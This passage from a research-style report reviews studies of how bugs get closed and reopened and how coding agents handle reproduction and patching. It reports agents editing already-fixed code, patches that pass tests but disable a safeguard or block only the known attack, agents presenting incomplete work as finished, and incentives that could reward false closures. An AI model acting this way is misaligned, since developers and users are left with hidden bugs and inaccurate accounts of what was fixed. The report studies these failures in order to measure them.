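The extra 1 keeps a person with one success out of one (0.5) well below a person with a hundred out of a hundred (0.99). In Vista, reopenings fell steadily as reputation rose above 0.20. But bugs from first-time reporters and from people whose reports had never led to a fix were reopened less often than bugs from people with reputations between 0.20 and 0.40. In Windows 7, these two groups had the lowest reopening rates.

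Zimmermann and colleagues believe that people at both ends of the scale argue less because experienced reporters know when a reopening is worth the effort, while people with a poor record may lack the confidence to ask for one. If so, a low reopening rate can mean that developers closed the reports correctly or that the users gave up. A team that penalised agents for reopenings would have to allow for this, because an agent could keep its rate low by closing reports too readily only when they came from newcomers.

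### How often closures come undone

The largest count of reopenings covers 589 open-source projects in the Apache family. Tagra, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting reopened bugs in open source software systems*, found 25,376 reopened bugs and 388,404 closed bugs that nobody had reopened, a reopening rate of about 6%. They also cite Mi and Keung, who found rates of 6% to 10% in four Eclipse projects.

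A reopening doesn't always mean that the closure was wrong. At Microsoft, testers sometimes reopened a bug because the fix hadn't yet reached the version they were testing. Tagra and colleagues read 370 reopened reports from 47 of the Apache projects and classified the reasons:

| Reason for reopening | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The patch did not work or caused new errors | 154 | 42% |
| The patch broke a build or a test when it joined the main code | 48 | 13% |
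| Bookkeeping, such as correcting a version number | 90 | 24% |
| The first assessment was wrong | 52 | 14% |
| No stated reason | 26 | 7% |

The 52 wrong assessments include 14 bugs that developers had wrongly closed as non-reproducible and 10 as duplicates. In those 47 projects, people reopened 5.3% of closed bugs, or about 53 in every 1,000. About 22 of those 53 were reopened because of a faulty patch, and only 2 because a developer had wrongly concluded that the bug could not be reproduced. The estimate of 2 is based on just 14 cases.

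False closures of this kind are harder to notice than bad patches, so people did not necessarily make eleven times as many bad patches. A bad patch changes the program, so a test may fail or another developer may notice new errors, but a false "could not reproduce" changes nothing, and nobody may learn of it unless someone meets the bug again. Reopenings after a wrong assessment came a median of 0.7 days after the closure, which suggests that somebody was already watching the report. One Apache Thrift report stayed closed for almost a month before a second developer reopened it and fixed the bug.

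*Studying re-opened bugs in open source software* (Shihab, Ihara and colleagues, 2012) reports that reopened bugs in the Eclipse Platform 3.0 project took an average of 371 days from first report to final closure, against 149 days for other bugs. Mi and Keung estimate a smaller difference, with reopened bugs taking 1.6 to 2.1 times as long. False closures may not account for all of the extra time, because difficult bugs are likely both to take longer and to be reopened. But some of it is clearly avoidable, because after a reopening developers have to reread the old discussion and work out the problem again.

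Shihab and colleagues also found that Eclipse bugs were most likely to be reopened after being closed as WORKSFORME, DUPLICATE or INVALID. OpenOffice had a similar pattern, with WONTFIX added. They reported much the same for the Apache web server, but Tagra and colleagues later discovered that some of the Apache records already had "reopened" in a field meant to describe the bug before its reopening, which makes that result unreliable. The Eclipse and OpenOffice results are compatible with the large share of bad patches among the 370 reports, since FIXED closures can account for most reopenings simply by being more numerous.

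### Closing reports by the clock

Some projects closed bugs without anyone trying to reproduce them. At the time of the 2014 study, Firefox's tracker posted an automatic message on reports that had gone a long time without comment. According to the message, a report that no second user had confirmed after three months was very unlikely to lead to a fix. If nobody changed the report within another two weeks, the tracker would resolve it as non-reproducible.

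The reasoning in that message is about whether a report will lead to a code change, not whether the bug exists. A crash that affects one user with an unusual file may be real even if nobody else ever confirms it. The rule also makes its own prediction more likely to come true, because developers are less likely to fix a bug once its report is closed. The rule may be one reason why Firefox had the highest share of non-reproducible reports in the six trackers and the lowest share of later fixes, though Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues did not test this.

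*Why are Some Bugs Non-Reproducible?* describes an Eclipse bot called Genie that closed neglected reports as WORKSFORME. The paper lists these closures under lack of cooperation, a factor behind about 4% of cases. Anyone who compares an agent with human developers should exclude such automatic closures first, because counting them as human decisions would set too low a standard for the agent.

Programs that close inactive entries are often called stale bots. *Understanding the Helpfulness of Stale Bot for Pull-based Development* (2023) examines one of these, Stale bot, during its first year in 20 large open-source projects. Each project sets how long the bot waits before marking an entry as stale and how long it then waits before closing it. The study covers pull requests, and closing one rejects proposed code without indicating whether a bug exists. Its results therefore can't be used to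 calculate a rate of false closures for bug reports.

### Did targets play a part?

None of these studies of bug reports compares closures before and after a team set a target, so none can isolate the effect of a target. Stories about programmers who game their bug counts don't establish that effect either. Wayne's example of spurious closures is an illustration without data, and the Microsoft complaints about brief attempts don't mention a count.

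Shihab and colleagues looked for one possible sign of pressure. They suspected that developers might close bugs quickly on certain days to shorten their queue, so they compared reopenings by time of day, weekday and date. The patterns were inconsistent. Bugs closed later in the year were more likely to be reopened in Eclipse and very slightly less likely in Apache. In OpenOffice, Wednesday was the only weekday with a raised risk, and the odds increased by just 3%. The calendar is also a poor proxy for a target, because it is the same for teams with and without a monthly quota.

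The closest thing to a comparison between workplaces is between the Vancouver company and the open-source projects. The company marked far fewer reports as non-reproducible, finished with them sooner and later fixed a larger share of them. Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. A business has more at stake and may work harder to reproduce each bug, or this one may have had a policy of closing reports as fast as possible. Such a policy would create the same kind of pressure as a resolved-bug target, but the study has no evidence that it existed.

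Tracker data alone may never be enough to tell whether human developers closed bugs wrongly. Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues cite a field study by Aranda and Venolia, who found that the history of even a simple bug depends heavily on social and organisational knowledge that the tracker doesn't contain.

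## Can agents tell when there is nothing to fix?

Bug trackers rarely show which closures were wrong, but experiments can, because the researchers know from the start whether each bug is present. Several groups have tested whether agents can reproduce real bugs and whether they leave the code alone when the bug is already gone.

### What a failed reproduction proves

Suppose an agent receives 100 reports, and 70 of them describe bugs that are still in the program. It reproduces 60% of those bugs, which leaves 28 that it failed to reproduce and 30 reports with no bug behind them. If it closes all 58 as WORKSFORME, 28 of the closures (48%) are false.

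In general, let *r* be the share of reports that are real and *s* the probability that the agent reproduces a real bug. Assume that it never "reproduces" a bug that is absent. By Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a probability on new evidence, the chance that an unreproduced bug is real is

*r*(1 − *s*) / (*r*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *r*).

| Share of reports that are real | *s* = 0.4 | *s* = 0.6 | *s* = 0.9 |
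|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.5 | 38% | 29% | 9% |
| *r* = 0.7 | 58% | 48% | 19% |
| *r* = 0.9 | 84% | 78% | 47% |

The share of incoming reports that describe real bugs matters as much as the agent's skill. When 90% of reports are real and an agent reproduces nine in ten of the real bugs, nearly half of the reports it can't reproduce are still real. In the 100-hour example, every report was real, so a failed reproduction never meant that there was nothing to fix.

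An agent that gives up early has a lower *s*, so its "could not reproduce" is weaker evidence than the same words from an agent that kept trying.

### How often agents reproduce real bugs

Saha, Moran and colleagues (2026) measured *s* directly in *Automatically Enhancing the Quality of Android App Bug Reports*. They ran an agent based on GPT-5.4 three times on each of 40 real bugs in Android apps. The agent could only tap, type and swipe, as a user would. Three other models judged from the screens and logs whether the bug had appeared, and their majority vote matched a human's labels in about 95% of a sample of runs.

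The agent reproduced the bug in 43.3% of runs when given the users' original reports, and in 70.8% when given complete instructions that the researchers had written by hand. If 70% of incoming reports were real, a bug the agent failed to reproduce would still be real 57% of the time with the original reports and 41% with the handwritten instructions. The reproduction rates slightly overstate the agent's ability, because the researchers left out eight bugs that their set-up could not reproduce, including four that require the user to rotate the phone. Counting those as failures lowers the rate with the original reports to 36%.

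Much of the difficulty came from the reports, which contained only about a third of the necessary steps. One report about the flashcard app AnkiDroid included the steps of typing a word into the "advanced editor" and pressing a button, but not how to open the editor or which dictionary to select. The agent looked for the editor in places such as the settings. When Saha and colleagues used a tool that fills in missing steps from a map of the app's screens, the reproduction rate rose to 68.3%, almost as high as with the handwritten instructions.

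Trying each bug three times helped much less than three independent attempts would have. With the original reports, the outcome was the same in all three runs for 35 of the 40 bugs. An agent that tests the calendar import with the wrong file, for example, will see no crash however often it repeats the test. The published rates imply that only 19 or 20 bugs appeared even once, so a bug that never appeared in three attempts would still be real with a probability of about 54%. If the attempts were independent, the agent would miss a real bug all three times only 18% of the time, and that probability would be 30%.

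The value of *s* also depends on the kind of software. The system in *AgentBug-Smith* (2026) reproduced at most 28% of bugs in harnesses, the programs that give a language model its tools and carry out its actions. The best general-purpose method reproduced 14%. Some harness bugs appear only when the language model behaves in a certain way. According to *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), that behaviour may depend on a long context, the state of the workspace and even the model's version. Plein and Bissyandé (2023), in *Can LLMs Demystify Bug Reports?*, reported that ChatGPT could reproduce half the bugs in Defects4J, a standard collection of Java faults. These rates come from different collections of bugs, so they don't show whether agents are getting better or worse.

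The formula's assumption about false reproductions looks reasonable so far. *AgentBug-Smith* reports 75 successful reproductions, and its developers inspected them all and judged 74 valid. This is only a partial test, because the study started from real bugs and did not measure how often the system would "reproduce" a bug that doesn't exist. An agent that does this often removes some of the baseless reports from the unreproduced pile, which raises the share of real bugs among the rest.

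### Changing code that already works

Gloaguen and colleagues built a benchmark called FixedBench to test what coding agents do when a reported bug has already been fixed. They took 200 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified and applied the reference patch before the agent started work. The right response was to leave the code unchanged, though agents could add tests, comments or documentation without penalty.

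The researchers tested five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B) in their developers' four harnesses. Conditions were favourable, since the agent could run the program and the fix was the latest commit. The agents still made needless code changes in 35% to 65% of tasks.

Gloaguen and colleagues compared four prompts on two of the models. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent correctly left the code alone, with a margin of error of about four to seven percentage points.

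| Prompt | What it adds to the report | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | Nothing | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit | A request to edit the code | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce | Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Abstain or fix | Reproduce the bug; if it is absent, say so and change nothing, otherwise fix it | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Telling the agent to reproduce the bug did not help Sonnet 4.6 and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. Results improved only when the prompt also listed "change nothing" as an acceptable result. Gloaguen and colleagues use the term "action bias" for the agent's tendency to act even when it should do nothing.

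Records of Sonnet 4.6's runs suggest that it could often tell the bug was already fixed. GPT-5.4 classified the agent's behaviour in each run, with a precision of about 80% against human labels. Under the "reproduce" prompt, Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged the fix in 79.5% of tasks but left the code alone in only 65.5%, so in at least 14% of tasks it acknowledged the fix and changed the code anyway. Under "abstain or fix", it acknowledged the fix in 81.0% of tasks and left the code alone in 80.5%. The difference between the two prompts therefore has little to do with ability. The "reproduce" prompt included an instruction to fix the issue whatever the agent found, and the agent often complied.

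Gathering evidence made more of a difference when the agent received the plain report and no further instructions. Sonnet 4.6 checked the project's history in 64% of the runs where it correctly abstained and 31% of those where it made needless edits. It tried to reproduce the bug before editing in 49% and 30%, respectively. Most of the needless edits were to code unrelated to the report, and nearly half of the runs with such edits included a change that didn't affect what the program does. An earlier write-up by ETH SRI, the Zurich laboratory where the researchers work, describes how the model GLM-5 found the existing fix, then wrongly identified a bug in unrelated code and changed that code instead.

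When the agents had no project history or working set-up, which made evidence harder to get, correct abstention under the plain prompt fell to 50.0% for Sonnet 4.6 and 52.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. Adding a test that showed the bug was gone raised the rates to 72.7% and 70.0%, so both agents still edited working code in more than a quarter of tasks. Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased its rate from 61.5% to 65.8%, a difference within the margin of error.

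### Leaving broken code alone

Needless edits waste effort and clutter the code, but they don't hide a bug. A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to a false closure. Gloaguen and colleagues had a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, attempt the original tasks and kept 150 patches that failed the tests. After applying each one, they gave the stronger agents the bug report. An agent that then changed nothing left the bug unfixed.

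| Model and prompt | Left fixed code alone (right) | Left partly fixed code alone (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, issue | 65.0% | 70.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6, abstain or fix | 80.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, issue | 60.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, abstain or fix | 88.5% | 93.6% |

The agents left the code alone at least as often when it was broken as when it was correct. The two columns cover different sets of tasks, and the partly fixed ones were harder, since GPT-5 nano had failed on all of them. Even so, in this experiment an agent's decision to change nothing was almost no evidence that the bug was fixed. The result also complicates the idea of an action bias, because the same agents, under the same plain prompt, changed fixed code too often and partly fixed code far too rarely.

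A patch counts as wrong if it fails the hidden tests. If some tests are so strict that they reject a valid repair, the agent was right to leave that repair alone. People had checked SWE-bench Verified for such tests, though perhaps not perfectly. Strict tests can't be the whole explanation, because the agents also resolved fewer of the same tasks when they started from the wrong patch. Sonnet 4.6 resolved 27.3% from the original code, 8.7% with the wrong patch in place, and 6.0% with the wrong patch under "abstain or fix". For GPT-5.4 mini, the rates were 24.4%, 5.3% and 2.9%.

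Offering abstention did no such damage on ordinary bugs that nobody had tried to fix. Sonnet 4.6 resolved 72.0% of those with the plain prompt and 72.5% with "abstain or fix", while GPT-5.4 mini went from 60.8% to 65.5%. The damage seems to occur when the code already contains what looks like a fix. This is common in real trackers, where a faulty patch is a leading reason for reopening a bug. An agent that picks up a reopened report may see the failed patch and conclude that the work is done.

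In both experiments, the agents moved towards whichever outcome the prompt described as success. They made more edits when asked to edit and abstained more often, both correctly and incorrectly, when told they could. This is consistent with the idea that a resolved-bug target would encourage false closures, but it doesn't show that it would, because Gloaguen and colleagues varied the instructions rather than a reward. No agent set a tracker status or was rewarded for closing a bug. They suspect that the action bias comes from training, in which most tasks require a code change, but they didn't train a model to check. If they are right, an agent trained on tasks that reward closure might have the opposite bias.

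### Finding bugs in correct programs

Some needless edits happen because the model can't tell that the code is correct. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, asked two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to find and fix bugs in short C++ programs from programming contests. They fed each edited program back to the model for up to 100 rounds. The model had no memory of earlier rounds, received no bug report and could not run the code.

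The damage rate is the probability that a correct program is incorrect after the next round, and the repair rate is the probability of the reverse. When Gemini made one small edit at a time to programs that had started out correct, its damage rate was 29% and its repair rate was 6%. Qwen's rates were 42% and 4%. The prompt for small edits allowed the models to answer that there were no bugs, but in these tests that was not enough to stop them from breaking correct programs. Letting the model rewrite the whole file did less harm. When Gemini did this with programs that had started out incorrect, its repair rate was 10% and its damage rate was 7%, though these figures come from its most predictable setting, in which it always chooses the most likely next word.

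Some programs never stopped changing. In one case, Gemini changed a length calculation from *l* − *k* to *l* − *k* + 1, then changed it back in the next round, giving a confident explanation each time.

Wang-Lin and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside Qwen that accompanies its belief that a program contains a bug. When they suppressed this pattern, the model stopped editing, so it left every correct program intact but repaired none of the incorrect ones. Making a model more cautious therefore does not make it better at telling good code from bad. The models were small and judged contest code only by reading it, so their rates are a poor guide to current agents that can run tests. But the same trade-off appeared when FixedBench's prompt gave agents the option to abstain.

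### Judging whether a report is valid

Some agents do better when their only task is to judge the report. In *ISSUELIGHTER*, Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 520 reports from the Python projects pandas, scikit-learn and mypy. They labelled a report valid if the maintainers had accepted its central claim, and found that 49.4% were invalid, with duplicates already removed. About two thirds of the reports in the final test were about bugs, and most of the others were feature requests or complaints about documentation.

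Their agent, IssueLighter, classifies each report and follows a procedure for that type. For a bug, it tries to reproduce the problem, checks whether a later version has fixed it, and otherwise looks for the cause in the code and documentation. It also uses a list of 13 common reasons why reports are invalid. Ran and colleagues tested it on 442 reports, 224 of them valid, and compared it with versions that lacked either the procedure alone or both the procedure and the list. The accuracy figures they report imply the following numbers of valid reports that each version wrongly called invalid.

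| Version of the agent | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list, no procedure | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| List only | 32 | 28 | 21 |
| List and procedure | 3 | 6 | 8 |

The full version rejected between 1% and 4% of valid reports. With GPT-5, about 3 of its 207 verdicts of "invalid" were wrong. That is far fewer than the formula would suggest from failed reproductions alone, perhaps partly because the agent usually had other grounds for rejecting a report. Only 26 of the 257 invalid reports were invalid because nobody could reproduce the problem, while 97 came from users who had misunderstood how the program should behave.

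The middle row resembles the FixedBench result. Giving GPT-5 a list of reasons for rejection raised the share of invalid reports it caught from 55% to 79%, but also raised the number of valid reports it rejected from 6 to 32. Adding the procedure raised the share caught to 94% and cut the wrong rejections to 3, so a better way to gather evidence reduced both kinds of error.

The maintainers, like the agent, sometimes made mistakes. In four cases first counted as errors, GPT-5 had accepted a report that the maintainers had closed as invalid. The researchers submitted new reports with the agent's evidence, and the maintainers merged fixes for all four. The labels follow the maintainers' decisions, so when the agent and the maintainers both reject a valid report, the agent's answer counts as correct. The true rate of wrong rejections may therefore be somewhat higher than the measured rate.

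The low error rates may not carry over to other software. Users of these libraries are often programmers who can supply a few lines of code that trigger the problem, whereas the Android users left out most of the steps. Ran and colleagues also excluded reports that had received neither a comment nor a pull request, because they could not tell whether those reports were valid. If a team has neglected its tracker, these may be the reports it gives to an agent.

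### Declining a bug because it is too hard

An agent can also choose not to attempt a bug that it accepts as real. *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters for Google's repair agent. In the first, a language model reads the bug report before the agent starts and estimates the chance of a successful repair. If the estimate is too low, the agent skips the bug. The second filter examines finished patches and holds back those that look wrong.

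On 174 bugs reported by people, 11% of the agent's unfiltered patches passed the hidden tests. The first filter alone raised the success rate among the remaining bugs to 21%, and the second alone raised it to 29%. Applying both strictly raised it to 53%, but developers then saw patches for fewer bugs. BouncerBench, a related benchmark, tests whether models reject reports too vague to act on and withhold patches that are probably wrong.

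Such abstention is useful to a developer with limited time to review patches. But all 174 bugs were real and needed a code change, so a decision to skip one is evidence about the agent's ability, not about whether the bug exists. Closing any of the skipped reports as "could not reproduce" would be a false closure. An accurate tracker would leave the report open with a note that the agent did not attempt it, and the resolved count would not change.

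## How often does an accepted fix leave the cause in place?

An agent can change the code and still leave the bug in place. People can detect a shallow fix only by applying a stricter check than the one the patch passed.

### Three lines in the right place

Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, once had a bug that doubled a figure's resolution each time someone saved and reloaded it on a Mac with a high-resolution screen. SWE-bench lists it as matplotlib-23476. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, explain how it arose:

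1. A figure starts with a resolution of, say, 200 dots per inch.
2. To suit the screen, Matplotlib doubles the figure's resolution to 400 and keeps the original 200 in a separate field.
3. When the user saves the figure, the serialization code, which turns the figure into data for a file, stores the 400.
4. When the user reopens the file, Matplotlib takes 400 as the original value and doubles it to 800.

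Matplotlib doubles the resolution by design, and the bug was that it saved the doubled value. The developers fixed this with three lines that restored the original value just before saving. The best agent found the right file and understood the doubling, but tried to prevent it by editing four files of display code. None of the 19 agents in the study solved this task, although the people who checked SWE-bench Verified had expected it to take a developer less than 15 minutes.

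The 19 agents all attempted the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and all failed the same 55. For 12 of those, the developers' patch changed at most ten lines in a single file. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the best agents' patches for these 12 tasks with the developers' patches. The agents always found the right file, but in 10 of the 12 tasks they misjudged the level or the scope of the fix. For example, they changed the code that calls a faulty function instead of the function itself, or the code that uses a wrong value instead of the code that produces it. In the other two tasks, one agent abandoned a correct fix halfway through, and another didn't know the right commands for the typesetting language TeX.

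All of these patches failed SWE-bench's hidden tests, so none raised a score. But they had passed the tests the agents wrote themselves, which could have been enough to get the bugs marked FIXED in a tracker where nobody else tests the work.

The figure of 10 in 12 doesn't apply to accepted patches, because Mehtiyev and Assunção chose tasks that no agent had solved. They report that these 12 tasks had an average of 2.4 tests aimed at the reported problem, compared with 1.2 for 25 tasks that every agent solved and that had similarly small reference patches. Some of the "solved" tasks may have had too few tests to expose a fix at the wrong level, but the difference was no longer statistically significant among the smallest patches.

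### Patches that pass and are still wrong

A bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, shows what a test can miss. When a user tried to create the point (1, 2) with automatic evaluation off, SymPy stopped with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted." The fault was in a safety check. With evaluation off, the function that extracts a number's imaginary part returned something Python treats as true, whatever the number was.

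The developers rewrote the check so that it rejects a coordinate only if its imaginary part is known to be nonzero. The agent CodeStory instead skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. The crash disappeared and every hidden test passed, but a user could now create a point with an imaginary coordinate, which the check was meant to prevent.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) uses this case to introduce PatchDiff, a program that looks for differences in behaviour between an agent's patch and the reference patch. It works in four steps.

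1. It applies each patch to a separate copy of the old code, runs the project's tests on both copies and records which functions call which.
2. It selects up to ten functions that the developers' tests call directly and that lead to the changed code.
3. For each function, it gives a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other.
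4. It tries to repair tests that fail with both patches, and discards tests that exercise unrelated code.

A test that gives different results for the agent's patch and the reference patch shows only that they behave differently, so a person has to decide whether the agent's patch is wrong. For the SymPy bug, PatchDiff generated a test that creates a point with an imaginary coordinate. Only the reference patch raised the error, so the agent's patch was wrong.

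Wang and colleagues examined the plausible patches of three agents on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the plausible patches failed. Using PatchDiff, they found that 29.6% of the plausible patches behaved differently from the developers' fixes. They inspected 77 of these and judged 28.6% certainly incorrect. They estimate that about 11% of all plausible patches were incorrect, inflating the agents' resolution rates by about six percentage points.

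Most of the divergent patches were therefore not certainly wrong. Nearly half of the 77 were close to the developers' code but behaved differently in some cases, and when a bug report is unclear, both versions can be defensible. But PatchDiff can find a wrong patch only if one of its tests exposes the difference, so 11% may be too low. The estimate also covers every kind of incorrect patch, including those that fix the cause but get a detail wrong. It is also dated, because the patches were written by much weaker models than today's.

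### When stopping the crash is the only test

The numbers for security repair are newer and clearer. A report of a security hole often includes a proof of concept, an input that triggers the fault, and many benchmarks count the hole as repaired if that input no longer crashes the program. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that by this standard GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex harness with at most $5 per task, passed 97.3% of SEC-bench, a collection of 300 C and C++ vulnerabilities. It also gives two reasons to doubt that score: the model may have memorized the published fix, and a patch can block one input without closing the hole.

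Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, collected 112 real bugs from 84 projects written in C or C++, Go and Rust, and put agents' patches through more checks. For each patch, they built the program, ran the proof of concept ten times, ran the project's existing tests, and finally ran the tests the maintainers had added with their own fix.

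One of the bugs shows why the last check matters. PHP's range() function lists the values between two endpoints. To decide whether to treat both endpoints as text, it added their internal type codes, but for some pairs of different types the sum gave the wrong answer. As a result, the call range(9.9, []) made PHP try to read a non-text value as text, and it crashed.

Le and colleagues compare two patches for this bug. The maintainers' patch replaces the sum with a direct check of the types. A more defensive patch leaves the sum alone and raises an error just before the point of the crash if either endpoint isn't text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's older tests. But PHP should accept a number together with a numeral in quotation marks, as in range(9.9, '0'). The defensive patch rejects that call, so it fails the maintainers' new test, which includes it.

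The researchers ran the same harness with three generations of Anthropic's Claude models.

| Model | Stops the crash | Passes the older tests | Passes the maintainers' new tests | Stops the crash but fails the new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 bugs |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 bugs |
| Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 bugs |

Opus 4.7 stopped 101 of the 112 crashes, but a third of those 101 patches failed the maintainers' tests. Nearly all the patches passed the older tests, so those tests were almost no help in telling good patches from bad ones. Le and colleagues consider a patch that stops the proof-of-concept crash but breaks part of a feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance and hides the vulnerability.

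This third and PatchDiff's 11% measure different things. SWE-bench already uses the tests that came with the developers' fix, so PatchDiff's incorrect patches had passed those tests. The 33 patches from Opus 4.7 would have failed on SWE-bench. They are more worrying for a live tracker, because the maintainers' new tests don't exist until somebody has written a proper fix. An agent working on an open report faces only the earlier checks: the program builds, the reported crash is gone and the old tests still pass.

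However, failing the new tests doesn't always mean that the cause is still there. According to *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), developers' tests often reflect both where the root cause lies and which repair strategy the developers preferred. A patch that removes the cause in another way could therefore fail. Le and colleagues also kept only bugs whose fix came with new tests, which probably favours well-maintained projects, and they ran each model only once.

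The blog post *PatchBench* (Vaughan, 2026) reports results for the same combination of Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol, which help to separate the two problems. The agent stopped the supplied crash in 97.2% of tasks, passed the security checks in 81.7% and the behaviour checks in 70.9%, and met every requirement in 59.2%. The drop from 97.2% to 81.7% is probably the best available indication of how often a patch stops the reported crash but leaves the program insecure. Many of the other failures come from patches that break something else.

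Le and colleagues also tested the effect of showing the agent the input that would decide its score. For the 62 Go bugs, they gave Sonnet 4.0 the short program that triggers the fault. The number of crashes it stopped rose from 43 to 59, but the number of patches that passed the maintainers' tests rose only from 26 to 30. For the 25 C and C++ bugs, where the trigger was usually an unreadable data file, seeing it changed neither number. A readable trigger is good evidence about a bug, and any developer would want it, but it helped the agent stop crashes far more than it helped it fix the bugs.

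### Six difficult vulnerabilities

The most pessimistic figures come from a new research unit at 1Password, which sells password managers. The unit tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious security holes in well-known software, including Linux and Chrome. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) defines a successful patch as one that closes all known ways to exploit the hole and doesn't wrongly change what the program does. The researchers chose only holes whose official fix was complex. They also limited the test to holes disclosed between March and May 2026, so that the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training.

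Each model produced 540 patches for each hole, or 6,480 in all. The researchers removed 400 because the model appeared to have looked for the official fix. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) sums up the remaining 6,080:

- 26.0% were successful.
- 20.1% closed the hole but also changed unrelated behaviour, for example by rejecting valid input.
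- 53.9% left the hole open, created a new one, or both.

The success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* gives a rate of 47%, which is close to the combined share of the first two groups.

More than a third of the patches in those two groups were fragile because they blocked the route to the dangerous operation but left the operation itself in place. For example, Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, had a vulnerability that let an attacker's text reach a component that could run it as code. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the text. That may stop the known attack, but an attacker might find another string that gets through. The proper fix was to replace the component with a restricted one.

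These rates are weak evidence about ordinary bugs. The study covered only six security holes, all difficult, and the results varied widely between them. Some prompts also contained deliberately wrong information about the cause or the fix. The success rate was 15% with wrong guidance, compared with 31% with vetted, correct guidance. 1Password acknowledges that the limits it placed on the agents may have held them back, and CyberScoop notes that the study left out newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

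The grading is a more serious weakness. Mierczuk and colleagues had the two models grade each other's patches and their own, and averaged the results. A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), cites figures deep in the paper to say that the automatic grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. The official Linux fix used as the answer key also contained a bug. The post says that 248 patches reproduced this bug and that the graders flagged it in 24 of them. That error made the patches look better than they were, whereas a security vendor exaggerating the danger would be expected to make them look worse. The post also notes that the study has no human baseline. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, but it has released all the patches, so others can regrade them.

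### The different ways to be wrong

Researchers who inspect patches by hand use categories that a pass rate doesn't show. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) calls a patch "semantically incorrect" if it passes every automatic check but doesn't fix the vulnerability. Among wrong patches that pass a benchmark, *ContraFix* (2026) separates those that are incomplete or block only the known input from those that damage the program's normal behaviour. The cases so far suggest a somewhat finer division.

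| Kind of wrong patch | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks only the known input | Spring AI: the agent neutralises certain characters | A different attack on the same component |
| Acts at the wrong level | Matplotlib: the agent changes the display code | A test that saves and reloads a figure |
| Disables a safeguard | SymPy: the agent skips the check for imaginary numbers | Input that the safeguard should reject |
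| Rejects too much | PHP: the patch raises an error for a valid pair of endpoints | Ordinary use close to the bug |
| Adds a new fault | Linux: patches repeat the bug in the first official fix | Comparison with the corrected official fix |

Only the first two kinds are always shallow fixes. A patch that rejects too much or adds a new fault may be unacceptable even though it removes the root cause. Subtracting the share of good patches from 100% therefore doesn't show how often agents treat the symptom.

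### Good fixes that fail the tests

Tests can also reject correct patches. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed, and at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, even though people had already screened it for this problem. OpenAI's later audit of SWE-bench Pro found overly strict tests there too.

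Faros AI, a software vendor, says that tests that reject good patches can rarely be identified from the task description alone, but become obvious when several good patches for the same task all fail. Some failures have other causes. Faros AI classified 12% of the cases as mechanical breakages, such as faulty imports, and 9% as incomplete work that the agent presented as finished.

Sometimes a correct patch is marked as a failure for reasons unrelated to its behaviour. In one of Le and colleagues' cases, an agent correctly fixed a bug in Fiber, a web framework, and then extended an existing test to cover the fix. The maintainers had changed the same lines in their version of the test file, and the scoring program recorded a failure because it couldn't combine the two versions. Such conflicts affected up to about 32% of cases in one complete run, so Le and colleagues now restore the original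 test files before adding the maintainers' tests.

These findings cast some doubt on the 12 tasks that no agent solved. OpenAI audited tasks that models often failed, where flawed tests should be most common, and Mehtiyev and Assunção selected theirs in a similar way. In one of their ten misjudged tasks, the agent made the change that the bug report suggested, while the developers redesigned the code. The agent's version might well have satisfied a user. The evidence is stronger in the Matplotlib case, because one can trace the doubled value into the saved file.

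PatchDiff found wrong patches among the tasks that agents had "solved", and OpenAI found unfair tests among those they had failed. These errors could offset each other in the total, so a score of 70% could be roughly right while crediting the agent with the wrong tasks. If developers then train a model on these results, both kinds of error affect what it learns.

### When a workaround is the right response

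Treating the symptom is sometimes reasonable. If attackers are already exploiting the Spring AI hole, it makes sense to ship a patch that filters the known attack string first. That patch may be ready within an hour, while replacing the component takes a week. Sometimes the cause lies in another company's software, and a workaround is the best the project can do.

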